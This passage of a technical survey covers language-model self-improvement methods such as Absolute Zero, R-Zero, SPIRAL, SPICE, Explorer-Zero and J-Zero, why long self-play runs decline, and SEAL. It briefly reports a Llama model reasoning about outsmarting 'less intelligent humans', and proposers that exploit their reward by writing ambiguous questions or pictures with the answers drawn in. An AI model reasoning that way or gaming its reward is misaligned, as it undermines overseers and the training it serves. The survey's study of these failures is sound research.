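The proposer's reward depends on the solver's success rate s, the share of its attempts at the exercise that succeed:

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

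The proposer earns 0 for a task that the solver never or always gets right, and 0.75 for a task that the solver gets right a quarter of the time. According to the paper, this favours tasks of moderate difficulty, but the reward is highest for the hardest task that the solver gets right at least once. With eight attempts, the proposer earns 0.875 for a task with one success and 0.5 for a task with four.

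Very hard exercises earn the proposer little on average, because the solver will usually fail all eight attempts and the exercise then earns nothing. If the solver has probability p of succeeding on each attempt, the average reward over n attempts is (1−p) − (1−p)ⁿ. For eight attempts, this is highest when p is about 26%. The proposer therefore learns to write exercises somewhat harder than those solved half the time, even though exercises solved half the time give GRPO its strongest signal.

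Zhao, Wu and colleagues tested the trained models on three programming benchmarks and six mathematics benchmarks. The table compares them with untrained models and with two models that other groups trained on human-made mathematics problems:

| Training | Starting model | Human-made problems | Programming | Mathematics | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | – | 56.6% | 23.9% | 40.2% |
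| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 0 | 61.6% | 39.1% | 50.4% |
| None | Qwen2.5-7B | – | 52.0% | 27.5% | 39.8% |
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 55.2% | 38.4% | 46.8% |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | Qwen2.5-7B | 8,500 | 54.0% | 38.5% | 46.3% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | 57,000 | 55.6% | 41.6% | 48.6% |

Absolute Zero's headline result is an average of 50.4% for its Coder version, against 48.6% for Open-Reasoner-Zero, the best rival in the paper's comparison. But the two started from different models. From plain Qwen2.5-7B, Absolute Zero reached 46.8%, which is 1.8 points below Open-Reasoner-Zero and about level with the model trained on 8,500 problems. The researchers' choice to start from the Coder version added 3.6 points, twice the Coder version's lead over Open-Reasoner-Zero.

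Practice on small programs raised mathematics scores by 11 to 15 points, which is still surprising. Some of the gain may come from side effects such as better formatting, since Qwen2.5 models can improve a lot on mathematics tests even when trained with random rewards. Llama-3.1-8B gained less, rising from 16.0% to 19.2%, while training on human-made problems raised it to 20.5%. Training the proposer as well as the solver added only 1.4 points on plain Qwen2.5-7B.

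The Llama model also produced reasoning about how to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao, Wu and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment" and recommend oversight of such training, but they don't show that the training caused this reasoning.

"Zero data" means that people supplied no training questions or answers for this stage. They did supply the exercise types, prompts, reward formula, safety checks and one starting example, a program that returns its input unchanged. According to the paper, the model could have started without this example. The Python interpreter supplied the outputs. Alibaba had already pretrained the model on a huge amount of human-written text and code, which is where its ideas for programs come from.

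### R-Zero

Python can't check the answer to a question written in ordinary language. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, did without an outside check and used the solver's majority vote as the answer key, much as TTRL does. They began with two copies of a base model, a challenger that writes mathematics questions and a solver that answers them, and trained the two in turn:

1. The challenger writes questions, and the solver answers each one ten times. The challenger's reward is highest when half of the answers agree.
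2. The challenger then writes 8,000 questions. The solver again answers each one ten times, and its most common answer becomes the pseudo-label. A program keeps only the questions for which three to seven of the ten answers match the pseudo-label.
3. The solver trains on these questions and pseudo-labels with GRPO.

If a is the share of answers that match the most common one, the challenger's reward is

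$$r = 1 - 2\left|a - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch. Before the penalty, five matching answers out of ten earn 1, nine earn 0.2 and ten earn 0.

The value *a* measures how often the solver's answers agree, though the paper calls it "empirical accuracy". Answers can split because a question is hard or because it is unclear. "How many natural numbers are smaller than 10?" has the answer 9 or 10, depending on whether 0 counts as a natural number. If the solver gives each answer five times, the challenger gets the full reward and the question passes the filter. The filter also has to remove questions with eight or more matching answers, because the solver would learn little from them. The vote is usually most reliable on those questions, so the remaining labels are less certain, and their quality falls in later rounds.

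According to the *R-Zero* project page, three rounds of training raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average on seven mathematics tests from 42.6% to 49.1%. The first round added 5.5 of the 6.5 points. Without the penalty for similar questions, which the designers added to keep the questions varied, the final score was 3.3 points lower, a loss of about half the gain. OctoThinker models, which other researchers built by training Llama models further, gained only 2 to 3 points.

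The solver also improved outside mathematics, but by less than it first appeared. The project page lists a rise from 37.4% to 51.5% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. In the 2026 conference version of the paper, the same model scores 50.6% before training and 55.5% after. The higher starting score reduces the gain from about 14 points to 4.9.

### Self-play in games

A game's rules determine who wins, so training on games needs neither questions nor an answer key. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained models on tic-tac-toe, a tiny form of poker called Kuhn poker, and a simple negotiation game. One model plays both sides, so its opponent improves as it does. The winner gets a reward of 1, the loser gets −1, and a draw gives both 0.

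The two sides of a game don't always have equal chances. In tic-tac-toe, for example, the first player is more likely to win, so a win from that side is weaker evidence that the model played well. The training software therefore keeps a running average of the rewards for each side of each game, subtracts it from each new reward, and trains the model on the difference. Without this correction, the models stopped writing out their reasoning after about 200 steps.

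After 400 training steps of playing the three games against itself, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 44.5% on eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge, up from 34.0%. A copy trained instead to imitate 25,000 games played by the larger Qwen3-32B averaged 39.7%.

Liu, Yu and colleagues found examples of habits that could carry over from games to mathematics, such as working through cases and calculating expected values, which may partly explain the improvement. But training on Kuhn poker alone, a game with three cards, raised the average to 43.4%, nearly as high as training on all three games. A game this small can teach only a little mathematics, so the base model probably also learned to reason at greater length and finish its answers properly. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions, gained only 2.0 points. However, a Qwen model that had already trained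 on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning also improved, which is harder to explain by formatting.

### Questions drawn from documents

Games and small programs cover a narrow range of subjects. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) widens the range by giving the challenger 20,000 web documents. The challenger reads a passage and writes a question whose answer is in the passage. The same model, as the solver, then tries to answer without seeing the passage.

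The questions became harder during training. Given a passage about the solar system, an early challenger generated a question about the Moon's diameter, which the passage states. A later one generated a question about an alien planet with perfect solar eclipses. The solver had to work out the planet's distance from its star using the size and distance of the planet's moon. The correct choice was the distance from the Earth to the Sun, which the passage also states.

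In a separate test, a fixed version of the solver answered 55% of the early challenger's questions correctly and 35% of the later one's. This drop could partly reflect faulty questions, because the software checks only that a question and its answer have the right format, not that the question leads to the answer in the passage. When the challenger stayed fixed instead, the solver's success rate rose from 55% to 85%, which shows a real improvement at the task.

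Liu, Jin and colleagues also compared formulas for rewarding the challenger. Theirs depends on the variance of the solver's results:

$$r = \exp\left(-\frac{(v - 0.25)^2}{0.02}\right), \qquad v = s(1-s)$$

where s is again the share of attempts that succeed. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with this formula and with those of Absolute Zero and R-Zero, leaving the rest of the method alone. The table gives the reward for different success rates, calculated from the formulas, and the model's average score on eleven tests after training. (For R-Zero, the percentages in the left column refer to agreement with the most common answer.)

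| Successful attempts | Absolute Zero's formula | R-Zero's formula | SPICE's formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12.5% | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| **Score after training** | **40.7%** | **43.6%** | **44.9%** |

The untrained model scored 35.8%. Replacing Absolute Zero's formula with SPICE's raised the gain from 4.9 points to 9.1. The 1.3-point difference between R-Zero's formula and SPICE's could be luck, but both formulas that favour an even split did clearly better than the one that favours harder questions. The designers' choice of formula therefore has a large effect on how useful the model's questions are.

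Other papers take their training material from search engines or from images the model generates. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), the proposer and solver both use a search engine, and the proposer writes questions that take one or more searches to answer. *MM-Zero* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to models that read images. One copy of the model describes a picture and writes an easy and a hard question about it, a second writes code that draws the picture, and a third answers the questions. The easy question tests whether the drawing matches the description, and a majority vote supplies the answer to the hard one. A 4-billion-parameter model gained about 3 points on average in the first round and nothing more in the next two.

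### Agents in simulated environments

An agent is a model that acts over many steps, for example by operating apps. Writing a good task for an agent is hard because the writer has to know what the environment allows and how to tell whether the agent has succeeded. AppWorld simulates everyday apps such as to-do lists and payment services, and its creators reported that producing the data took five months of human effort.

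In *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, October 2026), the proposer finds tasks by exploring the environment. It announces a task and then carries it out. Along the way it can mark subtasks as finished, and the software saves the state of the environment at each mark and at the end. The solver then starts from the same place with only the task description. It gets a reward of 1 if it ends in the saved final state. Otherwise, its reward is the share of the saved subtask states that it reached.

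The task must be possible, because the proposer has already completed it. The check is more reliable than a vote, because a program compares two states of the environment. A vague description could still leave the solver unable to tell which final state counts as success. A filter removes descriptions that name apps or objects the proposer never used or saw, but it doesn't guarantee that the remaining descriptions are complete.

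The partial rewards let the solver learn even when every attempt in a GRPO group fails. Suppose all eight attempts at a task with two subtasks fail, but four of them complete one subtask. Those four get a reward of 0.5 and an advantage of +1, while the other four get a reward of 0 and an advantage of −1. Near the end of training on AppWorld, 22% of the solver's attempts received no reward, compared with 39% in a version without subtasks.

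The researchers tested the method on AppWorld and on two text-based simulations, ALFWorld (household chores) and ScienceWorld (science experiments). They compared it with Self-Challenging, an earlier method in which a model that doesn't itself train writes both the tasks and the programs that check them. These are the shares of tasks that the agents completed:

| Training | ALFWorld, 4B | ScienceWorld, 4B | AppWorld, 30B |
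| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 17.1% | 7.0% | 25.2% |
| R-Zero, adapted for agents | 24.3% | 24.8% | 47.3% |
| Self-Challenging | 66.4% | 35.7% | 51.9% |
| Explorer-Zero | 85.1% | 42.9% | 59.7% |
| Human-made tasks | 95.7% | 49.6% | 62.7% |
| Explorer-Zero, then human-made tasks | 98.6% | 63.3% | 69.2% |

With 4-billion-parameter agents, Explorer-Zero beat Self-Challenging by 18.67 points on ALFWorld, 7.23 on ScienceWorld and 6.19 on AppWorld. The 30-billion-parameter agent completed 59.67% of the AppWorld tasks, close to the 62.65% it reached after training on human-made tasks. Scores varied by 2 to 3 points between tests of the same agents, so this gap is uncertain. The 4-billion-parameter agents were further behind the results of training on human-made tasks, by 10.6 points on ALFWorld and 6.7 on ScienceWorld.

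Training on self-made tasks and then on human-made ones gave the best results, which suggests that the model learns partly different things from each. But the combined run included 200 steps of self-play before its 150 steps on human-made tasks, and this extra training may account for some of the improvement.

The proposer's exploration of the environment was essential. When it wrote tasks from a description of the environment without trying them, and a vote among the solver's attempts decided the correct final state, the 30-billion-parameter agent scored 29.5% on AppWorld. The 4-billion-parameter agent scored 4.8% on ScienceWorld, below the untrained model's 7.0%. Letting the proposer act in the environment raised these scores to 45.8% and 24.7%, and subtasks accounted for the remaining improvement.

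### Tasks without a checkable answer

Most research on self-play deals with subjects such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer, according to the survey *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026). Something else has to judge the quality of a story or a piece of advice. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) used a third model as the judge and trained it along with the challenger and the solver.

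The challenger learns to write tasks on which the solver's answers get low scores from the judge, and the solver learns to get higher scores. If the judge stayed the same, the solver might eventually reach the point where the judge could no longer tell its good answers from its better ones. Training the judge on its own verdicts would only reinforce its errors. Chu and colleagues therefore trained it on pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how the models produced it:

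- The solver's answer should be better than the challenger's answer to the same task, because only the solver has trained to answer.
- An answer assembled from solutions to smaller subtasks should be better than one that the solver writes in a single attempt.

They checked these assumptions with an outside model, Claude Opus 4.8. It rated the solver's answer above the challenger's in 88% of the pairs at first and in about 66% later. But it rated the assembled answer higher in only 21% of the pairs in the first round and in fewer than half until the fourth, though the share later reached 70% to 80%. By this measure, most labels of the second kind were wrong during the first three rounds.

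The results for Qwen3-4B-Base are averages over eleven tests with checkable answers and three open-ended ones:

| Training | Checkable answers | Open-ended tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| R-Zero | 49.6 | 12.7 |
| J-Zero with a fixed judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| J-Zero | 54.4 | 20.8 |

The fixed judge accounts for 82% of the gain on checkable tests and 60% of the gain on open-ended tasks. The judge, Skywork-Reward-V2, is an 8-billion-parameter model that other researchers had already trained on preferences collected with human help. "Zero data" in the paper's title therefore leaves out both the pretraining data and a large body of human judgement about what makes a good answer. The researchers also used the benchmark scores to decide when to stop training.

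Even so, training the judge helped, especially on open-ended tasks. The advantage appeared only after the third round, roughly when the judge's training pairs became reliable. This timing fits the idea that a fixed judge eventually limits the solver.

### What checks the answers and where new material comes from

The methods divide the work between the model and its surroundings in different ways:

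| Method | What decides whether an attempt succeeds | Where new material comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Absolute Zero | Python | Programs the model writes, with earlier ones as examples |
| R-Zero | Majority vote of the solver | Questions the model writes |
| SPIRAL | Rules of the game | Games the model plays against itself |
| SPICE | An answer the challenger takes from a document | 20,000 web documents |
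| MM-Zero | Majority vote of the solver | Pictures the model draws with code |
| Explorer-Zero | A state the proposer reached | Exploration of a simulated environment |
| J-Zero | A trained judge | Tasks the model writes |

Scores from different papers are hard to compare, because the tests and settings differ. Liu, Jin and colleagues ran three of these methods themselves, along with a version in which the much larger Qwen3-32B wrote the questions and did not adapt to the solver. The scores are averages over the same eleven tests:

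| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | OctoThinker-3B | OctoThinker-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35.8% | 43.0% | 14.7% | 20.5% |
| R-Zero | 39.5% | 46.3% | 20.3% | 29.9% |
| Absolute Zero | 40.7% | 46.5% | 21.7% | 29.4% |
| Questions from Qwen3-32B | 43.0% | 45.6% | 21.0% | 28.2% |
| SPICE | 44.9% | 48.7% | 25.2% | 32.4% |

Absolute Zero, which uses Python as its checker, did little better than R-Zero, which has no outside check. Checking may still matter, because R-Zero trains on mathematics, which makes up most of these tests, while Absolute Zero trains on programs. Over three short rounds, training on a relevant subject may make up for some wrong labels.

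SPICE came first with all four models, but the size of its lead is doubtful. With OctoThinker-8B, seven of SPICE's eleven scores match the best score among the other methods to the first decimal place. Such matches are likely to occur by chance on a test with 40 questions, but not on one with thousands, such as MMLU-Pro. Another group would need to repeat the comparison before anyone relied on differences of 2 or 3 points.

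In a separate experiment that measured the documents' contribution more directly, SPICE raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 35.8% to 40.7% without documents and to 43.9% with them. Questions the model generated without documents thus produced about 60% of the full gain.

One reason to give models outside material is that they write a narrow range of questions without it. Yu, Mou and colleagues had several large models write 1,000 questions each without examples, then estimated how many distinct kinds each set contained. The most varied set, from DeepSeek-V4, contained about 12. Different models also favoured different subjects, which suggests that these preferences come from pretraining. When the researchers prompted with examples from a pool of 175 human-written questions, the estimate rose to as many as 29 kinds, compared with 20 in the pool itself.

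## What happens when the loop is run for many rounds

Many experiments in which a model judges its own answers or writes its own questions stop after about three rounds. In each round, the current model produces new material and trains on it, and the updated model starts the next round. If a better model also produced better material, each round would add more than the last. Improvement could also level off, or the model could start to get worse. Three rounds are often too few to tell which is happening.

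### Gains that approach a limit

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe levelling off with a pair of equations. The model acts as a solver when it writes an answer and as a verifier when it picks the best of several answers it has written. Training on the picked answers pulls the solver toward the verifier, so the gap between them drives the improvement. The researchers measure each role by its uncertainty U, which is low when the model gives its answers a high probability. With G for the gap, U_s − U_v, the equations are

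$$\frac{dU_s}{dt} = -\alpha(kG - b), \qquad \frac{dU_v}{dt} = -\beta(kG - b)$$

The numbers α and β set how fast the solver and the verifier improve, and k and b describe how strongly the gap drives both. Subtracting one equation from the other and solving gives

$$G(t) = G_\infty + (G_0 - G_\infty)\,e^{-k(\alpha-\beta)t}$$

where G₀ is the gap at the start and G∞ = b/k is the gap that remains at the end. If α is larger than β, the solver catches up with the verifier and both uncertainties approach a limit exponentially. In equal stretches of time, they cover equal fractions of the remaining distance.

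Suppose a model's accuracy starts at 40% and each round halves its distance to a limit of 52%. The first three rounds raise it to 46%, 49% and 50.5%, and all later rounds together can add only 1.5 points. The gains from three rounds of self-judging on logic puzzles shrank even faster.

The gains would compound only if β were larger than α. The exponent would then be positive and the gap would widen, because the model's ability to pick answers would improve faster than its ability to write them. If each gain were 20% larger than the one before, the model in the example would go from 40% to 46%, 53.2% and 61.8%. It would also need increasingly hard problems, since GRPO learns nothing from problems that the model always solves. Sun and colleagues assume that α is larger than β, so their equations describe how the gains level off but don't prove that they must.

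The curves were fitted to ten epochs of fine-tuning, in which the model learned by imitating answers it had picked, not from rewards. For Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, the exponential curve explained more than 90% of the variation in uncertainty. This is weaker support than it seems, because the training directly lowers uncertainty and many curves that flatten out look roughly exponential. A model can also become more certain without becoming more accurate, though accuracy did rise here, from 30.3% to 45.1% on the competition problems in the training set.

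An exponential approach to a limit never turns down. Many longer runs do.

### Fifteen rounds of six methods

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, ran six methods for 15 rounds each on Qwen3-4B-Base. The methods were STaR, Absolute Zero, R-Zero, SPIN, R-Diverse (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) and a plain loop that scored answers against the correct ones. SPIN trains a model to prefer human-written answers to its own, and R-Diverse extends R-Zero with stronger penalties for repeated questions.

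| Method | Best accuracy | Round of the best | Accuracy in round 15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain loop with true answers | 43.0% | 4 | 28.9% |
| STaR | 45.4% | 9 | 36.4% |
| SPIN | 47.6% | 7 | 37.4% |
| Absolute Zero | 48.3% | 9 | 41.6% |
| R-Zero | 48.7% | 9 | 44.3% |
| R-Diverse | 49.9% | 8 | 45.5% |

Every method peaked and then lost between 4 and 14 points. The paper labels the scores as accuracy on MATH, but the untrained model scores 68.0% on that test in the paper's main comparison, so the levels are hard to interpret. The rise and fall is still clear. Wang and colleagues saw the same pattern with Llama-3.1-8B, which peaked in round five, and on programming problems, where Qwen peaked in round six.

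SPIN's gains would have been limited even without the decline. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, show that its training converges on imitating the human answers, so the model has nothing left to learn once its own answers match them.

Other groups saw R-Zero's scores start to fall much sooner on the same base model. In the experiments for R-Diverse, R-Zero's average on seven mathematics tests peaked at 49.1% in round three and fell to 42.9% by round five, about the same as the untrained model. *Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also reports a peak of 49.1% in round three, followed by a fall to 34.6% by round ten, 11.6 points below the untrained model. According to Wang and colleagues, Huang and colleagues, who introduced R-Zero, had also reported that gains stall or reverse when training continues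 for many rounds. Wang and colleagues found the peak in round nine, which suggests that the timing depends on settings such as how much training a round contains.

### Wrong labels and faulty questions

R-Zero treats the solver's most common answer to a question as correct. According to VentureBeat's *Forget data labeling*, the accuracy of these pseudo-labels, measured against a stronger model's answers, fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third. The questions also became harder, so this drop doesn't mean that the solver got worse.

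Many of the questions also had no right answer. Li, Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Sol, a much stronger OpenAI model, check 200 of R-Zero's questions from each round for missing conditions, contradictions and unclear definitions. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in round one to 39.5% in round five. R-Zero's filter made this worse because it keeps questions on which the solver's answers partly disagree, and faulty questions tend to produce disagreement. After filtering, only 27.6% of the round-five questions were valid.

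To see whether this harms training, they put together 1,273 questions, 507 of them faulty, and had GPT-5.6-Sol repair the faulty ones in a second copy of the set. Training on the repaired set raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score on the mathematics tests from 46.2% to 49.9%. Training on the original set raised it only to 46.5%, so faulty questions alone can cancel nearly all of the gain.

Label accuracy doesn't always decline. In EasyRL, by Yu and colleagues, the accuracy of the pseudo-labels rose over three rounds. But EasyRL starts with some true answers and takes its questions from an existing collection, so neither a weak start nor a drifting proposer can make the labels less accurate.

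Wrong labels also cannot be the only cause of decline, because the plain loop of Wang and colleagues used true answers and still lost more accuracy than any of the other methods.

### Old tasks in new wording

R-Zero penalizes questions that share too much of their wording with others in the same batch. A proposer can avoid the penalty by changing the story and the numbers. For example, it can turn a problem about the heads and legs of chickens and rabbits into one about cars and their wheels, and the solver practises the same steps again. The penalty also doesn't compare questions with those from earlier rounds, so old questions can return.

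Li, He and colleagues measured repetition over five rounds by having GPT-4o compare new questions with the most similar earlier ones. In R-Zero, the share of new questions that repeated an old one rose from 71% to 84%, even as the penalty for similar wording fell. Their own method, R-Diverse, uses a separate model to translate every question into a short Python program with neutral variable names. R-Diverse then compares programs within and across rounds and penalizes the proposer for similar ones. With this method, repetition fell from 59% to 53%.

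Li, Huang and colleagues found the same concentration by a different method. They had GPT-5.6-Sol group 200 of R-Zero's training questions from each round by their underlying mathematical task. The five largest groups held 17% of the questions in round one and 69% in round five. R-Zero's wording check had split questions on the most common task into 22 clusters, which reduced the penalty because it depends on cluster size.

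When the researchers doubled the number of comparisons that a new question had to pass, repetition fell further, but the solver did worse. They suspect that the stricter check also removed harder versions of familiar problems, which are useful practice.

### Proposers that exploit their reward

R-Zero's proposer can exploit its reward by writing faulty questions, because an ambiguous question can earn the reward just as a hard one can.

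MM-Zero, which trains a model on pictures that it draws with code, is a clearer case. Li, Du and colleagues capped the proposer's reward for pictures that let the solver answer the easy question, so that it couldn't outweigh the reward for hard questions. When they removed the cap, the pictures increasingly had the answers written in them, and an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 52.3% after three rounds, compared with 54.1% with the cap. They looked at only ten pictures from each round, so the lower score is better established than the reason for it.

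This can also end progress in longer runs. According to Wang and colleagues' review of earlier work, a 2026 study by Luke Bailey and colleagues attributes the plateau in long self-play runs to a problem writer that exploits its reward.

### Loss of variety

The proposer in MM-Zero also gets a penalty when one type of picture becomes too common. Without the penalty, the model drew more and more histograms and other pictures that are easy to render. In that run, the model's average score rose from 50.3% to 51.7% in the first round, then fell to 51.3% and then to 49.4%, which is lower than its starting score.

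The solver's answers can narrow too. Wang and colleagues followed this in the plain loop by sampling eight solutions to each of 500 problems:

| Round | pass@1 | pass@8 | Different correct solutions per problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.70 |
| 4 (peak) | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.64 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.09 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.41 |

Ordinary sharpening would raise pass@1 while pass@8 stayed level or fell. Here both fell after round four, so the model was losing correct answers altogether, not just concentrating on its most likely ones. The figures don't show whether the loss of variety caused the drop in accuracy or both had another cause, such as too much training on similar material.

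### Learnable information

Two papers from 2026 try to explain all of these failures together. They argue that a loop can only keep improving a model if each round's data contains something new that the model can learn.

*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, March 2026) separates the patterns that a model can learn from data and reuse from whatever stays unpredictable to it. Random digits are full of information but have no pattern to learn, while one sentence repeated a thousand times has only a trivial pattern. Useful training data lies somewhere between the two, depending on the model's size and how much computing it can use.

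To estimate the learnable part, they train a model on the data and add up how much easier each token became to predict:

$$\sum_i \left(\log_2 \frac{1}{P_i(z_i)} - \log_2 \frac{1}{P_{\text{end}}(z_i)}\right)$$

Here P_i(z_i) is the probability of token z_i when the model first processes it, and P_end(z_i) is its probability after training. A token whose probability rises from 25% to 50% adds one bit.

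Liu, Qi and colleagues applied this to programming exercises of the kind used in Absolute Zero. Exercises in which the solver has to write a program contained much more learnable information than those in which it has to find an input or an output. Larger solvers found more of this information up to a certain size and less beyond it, a decline the researchers attribute to memorization. During self-play, the amount of learnable information fluctuated strongly but didn't grow, while the solver got worse and the exercises narrowed to a few patterns. These results fit the argument, but the experiments are small, and the main text doesn't give the number of rounds. The researchers also acknowledge that data can contain a lot of learnable structure that doesn't help with the task.

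The September paper, by Wang and colleagues, uses a simpler measure. After each round, they train a separate 160-million-parameter model on that round's questions and answers, then test how well it predicts the next round's:

$$C_t = \bar\ell(D_t) - \bar\ell(D_{t-1})$$

where D_t is the data from round t and ℓ̄ is the average difficulty of predicting a token, according to the small model trained on round t − 1. If the old data has a difficulty of 1.0 and the new data 1.3, then C_t is 0.3. If the small model predicts both equally well, C_t is zero and the round has brought nothing new.

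In all six 15-round runs, C_t fell below a tenth of its initial value one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Stopping after two consecutive rounds of low C_t would have given an average accuracy of 46.3%, compared with 39.0% in the last round and 47.2% if the best round were picked by test score. Checking the model on problems with known answers worked slightly better than using C_t, at 47.0%, so C_t is mainly useful when there are no such problems.

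C_t measures only novelty, although it is called "learnable information gain". Random text would score high because the small model couldn't predict it, and the faulty questions that ruin R-Zero's labels might score high too. Unlike the March paper's measure, C_t doesn't distinguish learnable information from noise.

Wang and colleagues also prove that a closed loop can't add information about the skill it is supposed to learn. The new weights depend only on the old weights and on random choices unrelated to the skill, and processing information can't create more of it. The proof is sound, but it is little help in predicting when progress must end. For example, the rules of chess contain all the information about which moves are best, yet a program given only the rules can still improve a great deal by practising. The proof also doesn't cover the plain loop, the paper's main example of decline,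 because that loop gets its true answers from outside.

### Runs that kept their gains

Several methods from 2026 did not decline in the rounds that their designers tested. The scores come from different tests, so only the changes within a row are comparable:

| Method | Rounds | Starting score | Final score | Outside help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R-Diverse, 4B | 5 | 42.6% | 52.6% | Two other models that compare questions |
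| MM-Zero, 8B | 5 | 50.7% | 54.5% | None during training |
| RemoteZero | 6 | 63.2% (after round one) | 71.3% | A fixed collection of questions |
| R-Quest, 4B | 10 | 46.2% | 51.9% | Labels from GPT-5.6-Sol at the start |

R-Diverse improved in each of its five rounds, but five were too few to show the later decline. When Wang and colleagues ran it for 15 rounds, its performance peaked in round eight.

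MM-Zero's 8-billion-parameter model was still improving in round five. Its average test score after each round was 53.0%, 53.1%, 54.1%, 54.2% and 54.5%, so the last two rounds together added 0.4 points. The paper's text gives 56.6% for round five, but the ten test scores behind that figure average 54.5%. The result is evidence against an early collapse, but it does not suggest that gains compound.

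*RemoteZero* (2026) trains a model, without any labels, to reason about places in images of the Earth. Its accuracy rose over six rounds but was levelling off by the end. It kept improving when the researchers repeatedly doubled the pool of questions, which suggests that the levelling off was mostly due to the data. But further rounds of *Dr. Zero*, which trains models to use a search engine, soon added little or nothing.

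R-Quest, the method in *Questioning the Questions*, has the longest run without a decline. Before the loop starts, the solver learns from GPT-5.6-Sol's labels to reject faulty questions. During the loop, the proposer loses reward when the solver rejects a question or when a frozen copy of the base model recognizes it as a repeat. After ten rounds, R-Quest was 17.3 points ahead of R-Zero. Removing the check for faulty questions made R-Quest collapse in the later rounds, while removing the check for repeats caused only a mild decline.

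R-Quest's best mathematics score reached 51.6% within the first five rounds and rose by only 0.3 points in the next five. Over all ten rounds, the model also became better at telling valid questions from faulty ones, which is part of the job of training itself. The solver's accuracy at this task rose from 64.8% to 72.9%, where accepting every question would score 50%.

### Whether the remedies are still self-improvement

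Liu, Qi and colleagues propose outside material, unequal roles and growing capacity as remedies for stalling. They did not train a model with any of these remedies, but other experiments give some idea of how well the remedies work and how much they leave the model to do itself.

Outside material has the most evidence behind it. Wang and colleagues tested their own method on Qwen3-4B-Base, with these averages on seven mathematics tests:

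| Version | Average |
| --- | --- |
| No stopping rule and no weighting | 50.2% |
| Stopping when C_t stays low | 52.5% |
| Stopping, and giving new material more weight | 53.6% |
| Both, then training on outside questions | 55.7% |

Stopping the loop in time produced the largest single gain, but this only avoids damage and doesn't keep the model improving. Adding questions from public mathematics collections then gained 2.1 points. The model produced and checked the answers itself, so this is still self-reward, but it no longer set its own tasks. The comparison doesn't include a run that used the outside questions from the beginning, so it doesn't show whether the closed rounds were worth doing first.

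Self-improvement becomes distillation when some of the training answers come from a stronger model. Sun and colleagues substituted answers from the much larger DeepSeek-V3 for some of those their models had picked. On competition problems, Phi-4-mini scored 1.2 points higher than with self-training alone, and Llama-3.2-3B scored 3.4 points higher. On grade-school problems, one model gained 0.1 points and the other lost 0.8. It made little difference whether the DeepSeek-V3 answers came early, late or evenly spread over the ten epochs.

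Similarly, Liu, Qi and colleagues still consider a loop self-improvement if the model reads outside documents and writes its own tasks about them, as in SPICE, but not if a stronger model writes the tasks and checks the answers. They would like the model to decide what to look up based on its own failures, but in practice people usually choose the material. For example, *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) adds human-written examples to R-Zero's loop for the proposer to imitate and the solver to practice on.

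Unequal roles rely on the idea that writing and checking a task is often easier than solving it. A model can therefore train itself as a solver beyond its current level, provided that its skill as proposer and verifier then catches up. R-Quest partly tests this. Its best score in five rounds was 49.9% with the judge of faulty questions frozen, compared with 51.6% when the judge kept learning. The model makes these judgements itself, but a tenth of its training data in every round consisted of the examples that GPT-5.6-Sol had labelled, so some of the judge's progress may come from the stronger model.

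Growing capacity means adding parameters or allowing longer reasoning as the tasks become harder. None of these experiments tested whether it gets a stalled loop improving again. The nearest case is DeepSeek's R1-Zero, whose accuracy jumped when its designers doubled the maximum length of an attempt. If a stalled loop improved after someone enlarged the network, the extra parameters alone might explain the gain. To show that the loop contributed, researchers would have to give the larger network the same amount of training from the start and find that it did worse.

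## Small models that write their own training data, settings or weight changes

In self-reward and self-play, the model supplies scores or tasks, but people decide how these change its weights. In a few experiments, the model makes part of that decision. It writes the text it will train on, chooses settings such as the learning rate, plans another model's training, or changes its own weights directly. For the gains to compound, the improved model would have to make better changes than the original did.

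### SEAL: writing text to learn from

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, introduced a method called SEAL, in which the model writes a "self-edit", a piece of text that determines how its weights will change. In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B has to learn facts from short passages well enough to answer questions about them later without seeing the passages. The passages come from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test. One round of training goes as follows:

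1. The model reads a passage and lists several implications of it. This list is the self-edit. The model writes five of them for each of 50 passages.
2. The training program fine-tunes a copy of the model on the passage and one self-edit, so that the copy learns to predict this text token by token, as in pretraining. To save computing, it trains only a small set of added weights, called a LoRA adapter.
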